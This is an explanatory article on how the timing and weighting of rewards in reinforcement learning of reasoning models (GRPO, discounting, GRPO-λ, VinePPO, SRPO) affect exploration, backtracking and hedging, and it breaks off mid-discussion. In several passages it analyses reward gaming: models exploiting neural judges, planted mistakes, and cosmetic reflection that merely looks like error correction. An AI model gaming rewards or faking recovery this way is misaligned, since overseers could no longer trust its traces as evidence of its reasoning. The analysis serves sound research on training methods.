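# How the timing of rewards within a reasoning trace affects exploration, backtracking and hedging

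## How reasoning models are rewarded, and what a trace contains

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working, often at great length, before they answer. The trace is all the text they write, including the final answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem and receives a score, and a training procedure then adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Usually, the score depends only on the final answer and is given once, at the end. Other designs base rewards partly on where something happens in the trace. They may give a higher score to a correct answer that comes early, or a separate reward for a step that corrects a mistake.

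These choices can affect how many approaches the model tries in the middle of a trace (exploration), whether it abandons a line of work and goes back (backtracking), and how long it keeps several answers open before settling on one (hedging). They also make some good behaviour hard to interpret. A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it may have learned either to recover from errors or to write text that looks like recovery.

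### Rewards from a program that checks answers

During training, a reasoning model attempts problems with known answers. It writes its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so two attempts at the same problem usually differ. Each attempt is called a rollout. A short program finds the final answer in the rollout, compares it with the correct one and returns a reward, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A reward given once, at the end of the trace, is called a terminal reward.

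Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of summing the primes below 20. The model adds them up and puts 77 in a box, a program extracts the 77, and the reward is 1. For code, the program runs the model's function against a set of tests. Training samples several answers to each of many questions, adjusts the model towards the correct ones, and then goes back over the same questions, sometimes hundreds of times. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and describes it as the dominant way of training large reasoning models after their initial training on text.

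An early and influential case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained without showing it any human-written reasoning. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the company sampled 16 rollouts per question, each up to 32,768 tokens long and later up to 65,536. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning between the right tags, but the reasoning itself was not scored. DeepSeek avoided using a second neural network as a judge because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large training runs. During training, the share of problems the model solved at the first attempt on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

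Because the checker scores only the answer, the method reinforces any trace that ends correctly, as *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out. A lucky guess receives the same reward of 1 as a careful derivation.

### From reward to update

The adjustment to the model follows a formula known as the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). In the form that Lambert gives, leaving out the averaging over many rollouts, it reads:

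$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and Δθ for the change to them. The token at position t is $a_t$, and $s_t$ is the problem and the trace up to that token. The term $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the model gave to that token, and the gradient in front of it is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the token more likely. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than expected. The update makes each token in the rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

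The formula allows a different advantage at every position. The most common method for reasoning models does not use that freedom. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict from each point in the text how the attempt will turn out. GRPO drops the second network and compares several rollouts of the same problem with one another. For rollout i in a group of G,

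$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token in rollout i receives this one value.

Suppose four rollouts earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 2/4 = 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so each squared distance is 0.25. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, or √0.25 = 0.5.

| Rollout | Reward | Reward − mean | Advantage of every token |
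|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 | +1 |

If the first rollout is 3,000 tokens long, every token gets an advantage of +1. With rewards of 1, 0, 0, 0, the one success would get about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so a success gets more weight when it is rare. Some versions skip the division by the standard deviation, which would change the advantages in the table to +0.5 and −0.5. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), which trains a small agent to get out of a room, is a recent example. GRPO also has terms that limit the size of each update and keep the model near its starting point, but these don't change the advantages.

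When all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) calculated from recorded success rates on about 215,000 mathematics problems that all rollouts would earn the same reward in 44% of groups at the common group size of eight.

Groups in which every attempt is wrong are the serious problem for exploration, because a terminal reward can only strengthen what the model already happens to do. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a small model a path-finding puzzle with ten branches, each ten nodes long. The model never found the right path, so it never earned a reward and never improved. A method that estimates each step's value by sampling continuations from it also failed, because all the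 continuations were wrong. When puzzles with five branches of five nodes were mixed in, the model began to learn and went on to solve the hard puzzles. Mixing in puzzles with only two branches did not have this effect. The model often tried two branches and then committed to an answer, which was all the easy puzzles required.

### One number for thousands of tokens

Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each part of a trace contributed to the reward. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) puts a typical trace at around 500 tokens for school-level word problems and at 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics; DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 23,000 on one such competition. The whole trace receives a single reward of 1 or 0, with no information about which tokens mattered. *FIPO* (2026) notes that GRPO gives every token the same credit, whatever it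 contributed. Standard practice also omits discounting, which would shrink a reward with delay, and token weights, which would enlarge the update at chosen positions.

Giving every token in a rollout the same credit works by averaging. Bay and Yearick show that, with rewards of 0 and 1, the GRPO update points from the average incorrect rollout towards the average correct one. Suppose half of a model's rollouts begin with "Okay, let me think" and the phrase makes no difference to success. Over many groups it appears equally often among the successes and the failures, so the upward and downward updates cancel and the phrase stays about as common as it was. A step that raises the success rate appears more often among the successes, so it becomes more common. The updates from any one group are noisy, however, because they also make harmless filler more or less likely, and a long trace contains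 a lot of filler. Zhang calls uniform credit a crude approximation that is still adequate for shorter attempts, but considers it much worse for agents that act over dozens of turns.

A plain terminal reward doesn't systematically encourage or discourage passages of "checking" that have no effect on the answer.

### A trace taken apart

The following trace is invented. The problem is 37 × 48, and the correct answer is 1776.

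> (1) Split 48 into 40 and 8. 37 × 40 = 1480 and 37 × 8 = 276, so the total is 1756.
>
> (2) I'm not certain about that. It could be 1756, or I may have made a mistake in the second product.
>
> (3) Wait, go back and use 50 instead. 37 × 50 = 1850 and 37 × 2 = 74, so 1850 − 74 = 1776.
>
> (4) The answer is 1776.

Line 1 contains a mistake, since 37 × 8 is 296, and ends in a candidate answer, which is an answer the model states in the trace before it has finished. Line 2 is a hedge, because it expresses doubt and keeps more than one answer open. Line 3 is a backtrack, because the model abandons its first calculation and starts again with another method. Line 4 gives the final answer, the only part the checker compares with 1776. Lines 2 and 3 together are corrective reflection, which is reasoning that replaces a wrong candidate answer with a right one.

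Suppose this trace is rollout 1 in the table above. Rollout 2 has the same line 1 and ends there with the answer 1756. Rollout 3 also has line 1, followed by "Let me check: 1480 + 276 = 1756, yes", and ends with 1756. This check is confirmatory reflection, which leaves the candidate answer unchanged, and here that answer is wrong. Rollout 4 splits 48 the same way but gets 296 on the first try and ends with 1776.

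The slip "276" occurs in the first three rollouts after identical text, and it collects +1, −1 and −1, a net push down. The correct "296" gets +1. After the wrong total, expressing doubt and going back gets +1, while stopping and rubber-stamping get −1 each. So one terminal reward, spread evenly over every token, discourages the mistake and encourages the recovery at the same time. (The sums are exact only if the update ignores length. The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so tokens in short rollouts weigh more.)

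But if the model becomes so good at recovering that all four rollouts end on 1776, every reward is 1 and every advantage is zero, so training no longer discourages the slip. A model trained this way could go on making and fixing the same small error indefinitely.

### Three explanations of a recovery

A reader who sees only the trace above could explain it in three ways.

On the obvious reading, the model made a real error in calculating 37 × 8, would have answered 1756 if it had stopped there, and corrected the error with a second calculation.

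Another possibility is a planted mistake, meaning that the model could have written 1776 straight away, but training had made the detour more likely by rewarding a correction more than a correct first answer. The model need not intend this. The reward must favor the correction, though, and the plain terminal reward does not, since rollouts 1 and 4 both receive 1.

Alternatively, the reconsideration may have made no difference, and the model would have ended on 1776 even with lines 2 and 3 deleted. Perhaps it had the right product available all along, and the written slip didn't affect later steps. Text that reads as checking or reconsidering but has no effect on the answer is called cosmetic reflection.

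All three produce the same words, so a reader cannot distinguish them from the text alone. They differ in what would have happened otherwise, which a finished trace does not record. Zhang's survey includes a related result about credit. If a hidden coin toss decides whether a system takes a certain step, and every recorded run succeeds, the records fit equally well whether the step raises the chance of success by one half or lowers it by one half. Zhang's proof concerns the effects of a step, not a model's reasons for producing it, but the obstacle is much the same because the runs that would settle the matter are missing from the record.

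The best-known example of apparent self-correction in the literature shows that a trace's wording is weak evidence that the model fixed an error. *DeepSeek-R1* prints part of a trace in which the model is solving an equation with nested square roots. The model squares both sides twice, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." DeepSeek presented this as a sign of reflection emerging by itself, and reported a sudden rise in the word "wait" during training. But the algebra shown before the "wait" is correct, the model has not stated a candidate answer, and the printed part of the new attempt begins by squaring both sides again. The rest of the attempt may have led somewhere useful. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) finds that "wait" and "alternatively" often mark reconsideration in these traces, so the words help locate it, but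 counting them cannot show whether the model repaired an error or only sounded as if it did.

Researchers who have the model as well as the text can learn more by running it again. They can cut the trace just before the slip and sample many continuations to see how often the model gets 37 × 8 wrong, and whether that rate rose when corrections began to earn a reward. They can also delete lines 2 and 3 and see whether the final answer changes. Zhang shows that such comparisons identify the effect of a step, provided that both branches start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. Feeding the text back in does not restore that state perfectly, so Zhang recommends repeating supposedly identical runs to measure how much they differ by chance.

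## Three meanings of reward timing: payment, discounting and token weights

Reward timing can refer to when the model earns a reward (for example, only at the end, or also when it states a candidate answer halfway through), how much discounting shrinks the reward, or which tokens get a larger weight in the update. These choices can vary independently, and they affect a model in quite different ways.

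Researchers often use the word "discounting" for token weights too. *Selective-Advantage Entropy-Adaptive Horizon GRPO* (2026) has "token-level discounting" in its subtitle, but how much it shrinks a token's weight depends on how unsure the model was at that token, not on any delay. The opposite confusion, which is harder to spot, can arise when a common shortcut in the training code makes a genuine discount factor act as a weight on late tokens.

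### When the reward arrives

Suppose a checker grades the first candidate answer in each trace, and in one trace that answer appears at token 600 of 1,000. The trainer could give the reward at token 600 or at the end. Without discounting, the total reward is the same either way, so the timing doesn't change the policy gradient, which depends only on the expected total. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that if a response's reward is the sum of its token rewards, discounted or not, the trainer can estimate the policy gradient without bias from that sum alone.

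The timing of a reward does affect the noise in the updates. Trainers commonly credit a token only with rewards that arrive after it, since it cannot have caused earlier ones. If the reward in a 1,000-token trace arrives at token 600, the last 400 tokens get no credit. If the same reward arrives at the end, each of those 400 tokens gets an update that averages to zero but varies between rollouts.

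An intermediate reward changes what the model learns when it changes the trace's total reward. If the trainer gives 0.5 for a correct candidate answer and 0.5 for a correct final answer, a trace in which the model finds the correct answer and then abandons it receives 0.5 instead of 0. Progress rewards, which reward steps that bring the model closer to a correct answer, can change the total in the same way.

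### What a discount does to a terminal reward

Count time from the end of the prompt, so that the model writes token t at step t and a trace of T tokens earns its terminal reward r at step T. With a discount factor γ, the reward is worth $\gamma^T r$, and training tries to increase its expected value:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} r\right]$$

The probability of a whole trace is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of that probability is a sum over tokens. Differentiating the expectation gives

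$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma^{T} r \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

The factor $\gamma^T r$ stands outside the sum, so every token in a trace gets the same multiplier. Discounting a terminal reward therefore favours shorter traces but no particular position within a trace. With γ = 0.999, a correct trace of 500 tokens gets a reward of 0.61 and one of 1,000 tokens gets 0.37. In a GRPO group made up of these two traces and two failures, the correct traces have advantages of +1.41 and +0.48. Without the discount, both advantages would be +1.

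The discount also affects problems the model always solves. A group of four correct rollouts would otherwise produce no update, but with discounting it produces one whenever the lengths differ. With γ = 0.9999 and correct traces of 900, 1,000, 1,000 and 1,100 tokens, the rewards range only from 0.914 for the shortest to 0.896 for the longest, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, so the advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Because of this division, a milder discount would give advantages of about the same size, and they would still depend only on length.

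### How late tokens come to weigh more

*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) gives the exact gradient for rewards that may arrive at any step. Each token's update has two discount factors. The first is $\gamma^t$, because the token comes $t$ steps after the start. The second is inside the sum of rewards from that token onwards, which for a terminal reward is $\gamma^{T-t} r$. Multiplying this sum by $\gamma^t$ gives $\gamma^T r$, as above.

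Many programs leave out $\gamma^t$. The multiplier is then $\gamma^{T-t} r$ alone, so the last token gets the full reward and earlier tokens get less. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, the first token is 999 steps before the last, so it gets about 0.00004 of the reward if γ = 0.99 and about 0.90 if γ = 0.9999. With the smaller value, the model would learn almost nothing about how to open a long trace, while the larger value favors later tokens only slightly. Both values still favor short traces, because a token gets more of the reward when the trace ends sooner.

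Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020), in *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, report that practitioners usually drop the factor, including in PPO. On simulated robots, a discount below 1 always gave the best results, even though the score was the undiscounted reward. They attribute this partly to lower noise and partly to easier learning for PPO's second network. GRPO has no such network, so the second benefit does not apply to it.

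Nota and Thomas prove that the shortcut of dropping the factor produces an update that need not be the gradient of any function. Their counterexample resembles a two-token trace in which the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it chooses correctly twice. The exact gradient shrinks both choices' updates by γ, while the shortcut shrinks only the first. The resulting updates cannot be the gradient of a function, because the function's change between two policies would depend on the path taken between them. They also construct a task in which the shortcut drives the agent towards the worst possible behaviour, but that task has γ = 0 and rewards at several steps, which is very different from a terminal reward with γ near 1. *Analysis of On-policy Policy Gradient Methods under the Distribution Mismatch* (2025) shows that the underlying mismatch vanishes as γ approaches 1.

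Some designs deliberately give late steps more weight. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) train a model to answer questions about a database by writing SQL queries, running them and revising. Each step is a round of thought, query and result, and step t of T receives $0.98^{T-t}$ of the outcome reward. They reason that early steps lay the foundation while late steps directly determine the outcome. Over five steps the difference is small, since the first step keeps 0.98⁴ = 0.92 of the reward. But they then standardise the values over all steps in the group, whatever their position. If every run succeeds in five steps, the outcome part of the advantage rises from −1.4 at the first step to +1.4 at the last, regardless of what the steps contained.

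When Dai and colleagues removed the discount, accuracy fell on BIRD, a standard text-to-SQL test. The comparison does not show why, because the discount, $0.98^{T-t}$, favours both late steps and runs with fewer steps. Their full method, which includes separate rewards for individual steps, beat GRPO by an average of 3.25 points with a 4-billion-parameter model.

The effect of late weighting on mistakes and repairs depends on where the failed rollouts end. In the earlier group of rollouts for 37 × 48, one rollout makes the slip "276", repairs it and succeeds, while two others make the same slip and fail. Suppose that each advantage is multiplied by $0.999^{T-t}$, and that the repair comes 800 tokens after the slip and 100 tokens before the end.

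- If the failed rollouts stop 100 tokens after the slip, the slip collects 0.41 − 0.90 − 0.90, or about −1.40, and the repair gets +0.90. Uniform credit would give −1 and +1, so the weighting discourages the slip more.
- If the failed rollouts carry on for 900 tokens after the slip, it collects only −0.41, while the repair still gets +0.90. The push towards repairing is now more than twice the push against slipping.

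### Tokens that cannot affect the reward

*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes uniform credit as a failure of credit assignment. However, the expected update for a filler token that cannot affect the reward is exactly zero, so its updates cancel out over many rollouts.

To see why, take a point s in the trace where the choice of the next token a makes no difference, and let V be the expected reward from there. Then

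$$\mathbb{E}\left[r\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right] = V \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = V\,\nabla_\theta \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

Suppose the model writes "So" with probability 0.7 and "Thus" with probability 0.3, and half of its rollouts succeed whichever word it writes. A single parameter θ controls the preference for "So". Each "So" changes θ by +0.3 times the reward, and each "Thus" changes it by −0.7 times the reward, because rarer choices get larger updates. The average change in θ is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.

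If "Thus" raised the success rate to 60%, the average push would be 0.105 − 0.126 = −0.021, a slow drift towards "Thus". The push from any one rollout varies around that average with a standard deviation of about 0.23, even after the trainer subtracts the mean reward, so the drift takes about 120 rollouts to become as large as the noise. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the noise to the fact that each token's update includes the contributions of all the other tokens to the outcome, which in a long trace vary far more than the token's own contribution. Uniform credit is therefore noisy but not biased towards filler.

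If the average update for an irrelevant phrase is zero, multiplying updates by a fixed weight for each position keeps that average at zero. Such weights change how fast the model learns at different points in the trace, but they cannot make it learn that an irrelevant phrase is useful.

The exception most relevant to reflection is length normalisation, the division by token count in the original GRPO formula, which *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) reproduces. Suppose a trace is beyond repair by token 500, and the model can either stop or write 500 more tokens of empty checking. The advantage is −1 in both cases. Each token gets −1/500 if the model stops and −1/1,000 if it goes on, so training shifts the model towards going on. When the answer is already right and the advantage is +1, the same division shifts it towards stopping. The formula therefore encourages cosmetic reflection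 when the model is failing. Dividing by a fixed number instead removes the effect.

A discount also breaks the cancellation, because with γ = 0.999, 200 tokens of checking reduce the reward by 18% even if they change nothing. Filler also matters if it pushes the answer past a limit on trace length. GRPO's clipping, which stops an update once a token's probability has moved far enough, makes the cancellation inexact after the first update on a batch. Since all tokens share the same parameters, learning at one point in the trace can also alter an irrelevant choice elsewhere.

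### GRPO-λ and its position weights

An eligibility trace is an older idea in reinforcement learning and is not a reasoning trace. It is a fading record of recent choices. When something surprising happens, the trainer gives full credit to the latest choice, λ times as much to the one before, λ² to the one before that, and so on, with λ between 0 and 1. PPO uses the idea together with its second network, which estimates the prefix value V, the probability that the model ends with a correct answer if it continues from a given point. The surprise at token t is

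$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

and the token's advantage is $\delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$. A good network would register a negative surprise at a slip and a positive one at its repair. If the network has learned nothing and V never changes, the only surprise comes at the end (taking γ = 1), and with λ = 0.99 a token 100 steps earlier gets 0.37 of it.

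Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, bring eligibility traces to GRPO, which has no second network. They first prove that the trainer can sum over surprises instead of over tokens. Writing $g_t$ for the gradient of the log-probability of token t,

$$\sum_t A_t\, g_t = \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, g_{t-l}$$

where the inner sum runs back to the first token. They then need a value for each surprise, and they use the rollout's ordinary GRPO advantage at every position.

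That substitution changes the meaning of the formula. The trainer now records the same full-sized surprise at every token, although nothing surprising happens at most of them. An early token collects fading credit from all the surprises after it, while the last token collects only its own. With γ = 1, the rollout's advantage reaches token t multiplied by

$$w_t = 1 + \lambda + \dots + \lambda^{T-t} = \frac{1-\lambda^{T-t+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

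For λ = 0.99, this weight is close to 100 for most of a long trace and falls to 1 over the last few hundred tokens. Parthasarathi and colleagues call this variant ε-trace. A simpler one, ε-weight, multiplies each token's own update by a sum that grows from the start of the trace, $(1-\lambda^{t})/(1-\lambda)$. These weights run in the reverse order, from 1 for the first token to almost 100 for late ones.

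Both variants come in two styles. "Recent" is the standard one, where credit fades with distance back from the current token. "Both" takes the larger of two fading weights, one counted back from the current token and the other counted forward from the first, and is meant to make early tokens count as much as late ones. The motivation is that GRPO's baseline, the group's average reward, is estimated at the prompt and becomes less accurate later in the trace. Parthasarathi and colleagues bound the error by the probability that a trace has already ended. This bound holds only on average over prefixes, since a mistake in the first line can cut the prefix value from 0.5 to 0.1 long before any trace could end.

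The next table gives the weights for a 256-token trace with λ = 0.99. They apply the first time the trainer uses a batch, so they don't include clipping. The weights follow from the published formulas, but the table omits a further factor in ε-weight, between 1 and 1.5, that depends on each token's probability.

| Token | GRPO | "Recent", ε-trace | "Recent", ε-weight | "Both", ε-trace | "Both", ε-weight |
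|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 256 | 1 |
| 64 | 1 | 86 | 47 | 116 | 55 |
| 128 | 1 | 73 | 72 | 73 | 95 |
| 192 | 1 | 48 | 85 | 48 | 124 |
| 256 | 1 | 1 | 92 | 1 | 145 |
| Average | 1 | 64 | 64 | 88 | 88 |

The "both" style strengthens ε-trace's bias towards the opening and ε-weight's bias towards the ending.

Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on four sets of mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The "recent" ε-trace version raised average accuracy across five tests and the four training sets from 33.4% to 34.6% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, from 33.5% to 36.3% for R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from 14.2% to 20.0% for R1-Distill-LLaMA-3B, and from 42.9% to 45.1% for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The 7B model improved by 4.5 points when trained on one set but by 0.1 when trained on another.

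If position were responsible for the gains, the mirror-image variants should differ. Parthasarathi and colleagues found that ε-trace and ε-weight performed similarly on average during training. Their test scores for the two 1.5B models allow a closer check. These are the averages over both models and all four training sets:

| Version | Favours | λ = 0.98 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recent", ε-trace | early tokens | 35.2% | 35.7% |
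| "Recent", ε-weight | late tokens | 30.9% | 35.2% |
| "Both", ε-trace | early tokens | 32.8% | 33.9% |
| "Both", ε-weight | late tokens | 35.8% | 36.3% |

Plain GRPO scored 33.5%. The mirror images score close to each other only at λ = 0.99 in the "recent" style. Early weighting does better in the "recent" style and late weighting in the "both" style, so neither is consistently better. Single results also vary widely. For example, one version trained on one problem set scored 40.3% with the first model and 25.5% with the second. When R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B trained on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, all eight versions scored below GRPO.

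The versions all use a much larger multiplier than GRPO, averaging 64 or 88 instead of 1. The training code caps the overall size of each update, so the model does not move 64 times as far. But GRPO also penalizes drift from the starting model, and GRPO-λ leaves that penalty's coefficient at 0.04 while multiplying everything else, so the penalty becomes about 64 times weaker relative to the reward. Parthasarathi and colleagues report more drift than with GRPO and suggest that the extra freedom may help exploration.

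GRPO-λ also raises every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, which the GRPO baseline does not do. The expected update depends on the gap between the advantages of success and failure. When one rollout in eight succeeds, this gap changes little, because each failure had an advantage of only −0.38. When seven in eight succeed, the lone failure's advantage rises from −2.65 to −0.1, and the gap shrinks from 3.02 to 0.48. The change therefore shifts training from easy problems towards hard ones.

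The gains therefore look more like a result of these changes than of position. The published comparisons do not include a direct test, which would give plain GRPO the same limit on negative advantages and a uniform weight of 64. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* avoids the problem by rescaling its token weights so that the total credit stays the same, which means any gain has to come from how the credit is spread.

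The experiments measured accuracy, not backtracking. The limit of 256 tokens for the three smaller models and 768 for the largest left little room for backtracking in the traces. In a trace of 20,000 tokens, the "recent" ε-trace weights would be almost flat until the last few hundred tokens.

### Early, middle or late

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, argue for giving more weight to later tokens. They added a bonus to the magnitude of each token's advantage, whether positive or negative. The bonus grew towards the end of the response in one version and towards the beginning in another. The late bonus led to higher accuracy than the early bonus or no bonus. It also led to longer responses, averaging 1,146 tokens, compared with 904 for the early bonus.

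In a second experiment, they applied the late bonus for 100 training steps after progress had levelled off. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 44.2% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 51.6% to 53.7% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But the printed settings don't match the description. The bonus is 0.1 × σ(15(l − n)), where l runs from 0 at the start of the response to 1 at the end and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. With the printed value n = −0.5, the bonus is practically flat, going from 0.0999 at the first token to 0.1000 at the last. With n = +0.5 it would climb from almost nothing to 0.1, so the printed value is probably a misprint. If the code did use n = −0.5, the experiment tested slightly larger updates at every token.

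Deng and colleagues also measured how much individual tokens affect the outcome. They replaced a token the model had been uncertain about with the most likely alternative, then sampled continuations from both versions. Replacing tokens in the first fifth of the response changed accuracy substantially, while replacing them in the last fifth hardly changed it. The tokens that were best to train on therefore had the least influence on the answer.

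Teng, Bai and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason in *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage*. They estimated the prefix value at each token by sampling eight continuations and counting the correct ones. Early in a trace, the true values all lie near the model's average success rate on the problem, so the estimated advantages often had the wrong sign. Suppose a good early step raises the success rate from 50% to 55%. Eight continuations would show an improvement (more than four successes) 48% of the time, a decline (fewer than four) 26% of the time, and no change otherwise. Near the end of the trace, the outcome is almost settled, so the estimates are reliable. Training on these token-by-token estimates gave worse results than plain GRPO.

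They concluded that the early part should still be measured, but only at a single point. Their method, SKPO, cuts the trace at a random point between one sixth and one half of its usual length and samples eight continuations from there. The early segment's reward is the average result of these continuations. Each continuation starts from the segment followed by the original problem, so the model can ignore a bad beginning. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SKPO averaged 42.5% accuracy over eight tests, against 30.2% for GRPO and 40.9% for the best competing method.

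Rewarding the early segment for its continuations accounts for only about 2 points of that 14-point advantage over GRPO, though. On the six mathematics tests, the full method averages 48.7% and GRPO 34.3%, while a version that scores the early segment by its own complete response reaches 46.6%.

Teng and colleagues also compared the quality of partial reasoning. They took correct responses from SKPO and two competing methods, cut them off at many points, and had another model, GPT-5-nano, try to finish them. GPT-5-nano succeeded more often with SKPO's responses when it took over between 20% and 50% of the way through. Since all the original responses ended correctly, SKPO's had apparently reached a promising position sooner. That could mean fewer early errors, or the same number of errors corrected faster.

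These findings are compatible. Early tokens influence the outcome more than late ones, but they are harder to credit because a trainer needs many samples to tell good ones from bad. GRPO-λ provides little evidence for favoring either early or late tokens, because its early-weighted and late-weighted versions both sometimes beat GRPO.

None of these experiments measured how often a model made an error and repaired it. Deng and colleagues come closest. They give examples in which the model trained on the late bonus tries a wrong approach and backtracks, and they counted expressions such as "wait", "correction" and "let's check". These rose from an average of two per hundred responses under GRPO to four with the late bonus. A model can backtrack without these words, but if it usually uses them, backtracking like that in the examples was very rare.

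## Rewards for progress in the middle of a trace

A position weight gives the same weight to the 500th token of every trace, whether the model is making a breakthrough there or repeating itself. Other designs try to measure what each step contributed. Most of them rely on some version of the prefix value, the model's chance of reaching a correct answer from a given point. By this measure, a step helps if it raises the prefix value and hurts if it lowers it, wherever it comes in the trace.

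A trainer can use such a measurement to divide up the credit for the final answer, in which case the model still gains only by getting answers right. If the trainer instead rewards progress itself, the model may find ways to earn that reward without getting more answers right.

### Estimating the prefix value

PPO's second network is supposed to predict the prefix value. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2025), in *VinePPO*, found that it does this badly, and that it barely beats chance at ranking alternative next steps. Their method replaces the network with sampling. The trainer feeds the problem and the trace so far back into the model, lets the model finish K times, and takes the share of correct endings:

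$$\hat V(s) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} R(\eta_k)$$

Here $\eta_k$ is the k-th continuation from point s, and R is 1 if the continuation ends correctly and 0 otherwise. The advantage of a step is the estimate after it minus the estimate before it. For the last step, the actual reward replaces the estimate after it. To save computation, VinePPO calculates one advantage per reasoning step and gives it to every token in the step. The model does not train on the extra continuations.

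Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem, so its prefix value starts at 0.5. The value rises to 0.8 when the model picks a good method, falls to 0.3 when it makes a mistake, and returns to 0.8 when it fixes the mistake. The model then finishes correctly.

| Step | Prefix value before | After | Advantage in VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks a good method | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.3 |
| Makes a slip | 0.8 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
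| Repairs it | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| Finishes correctly | 0.8 | 1 | +0.2 |

GRPO would give all four steps the same positive advantage and rely on failed rollouts to discourage the slip, while VinePPO discourages it within a single successful trace.

The reward is still 1 for a correct final answer, so the training objective is unchanged. For any K, the average update is the same as with a plain terminal reward, and only the noise differs. If the model always repairs a certain mistake, continuations from just after the mistake succeed as often as continuations from just before it. The prefix value therefore stays at 0.8, and both the mistake and the repair get an advantage of zero.

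Kazemnejad and colleagues trained two models, with 1.1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on school and competition mathematics. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO, and it matched their best scores in as little as a third of the time, although each round of training usually took longer. They also found that most reasoning steps hardly affect the chance of success.

Sampling takes a lot of compute when traces are long. In *RREDCoT*, Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used 100 GPU-hours to estimate prefix values for just 30 competition problems, with at most 40 segments per trace. Shortening the continuations to save time cut off many that would have ended correctly. *ProcessThinker* (2026), which scores steps in video reasoning by the success rate of sampled continuations, also reports heavy compute use, as well as noisy scores. The noise can outweigh the benefit, as Teng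 and colleagues found with token-by-token estimates.

### Going back to the error and trying again

Sampling from one well-chosen point takes less compute. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) introduces Self-Reset Policy Optimization (SRPO), which lets the model choose that point. The model attempts a problem until a rollout fails. It then receives its failed trace, divided into numbered thoughts, and identifies the first wrong one. The trainer cuts the trace just before that thought and samples four continuations.

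These four form their own GRPO group, so their advantages reflect only what happened after the cut. The trainer masks the shared prefix, which leaves it out of the update. The rest of the batch is four ordinary rollouts from the start of the problem.

Samanta and colleagues analyse an idealised version that always resets to a point where a clearly better next step exists. If a tenth of the points the model visits are like this, their bounds imply that the idealised version needs a hundredth as many samples as random resets, and that its guaranteed improvement per round is about five times as large.

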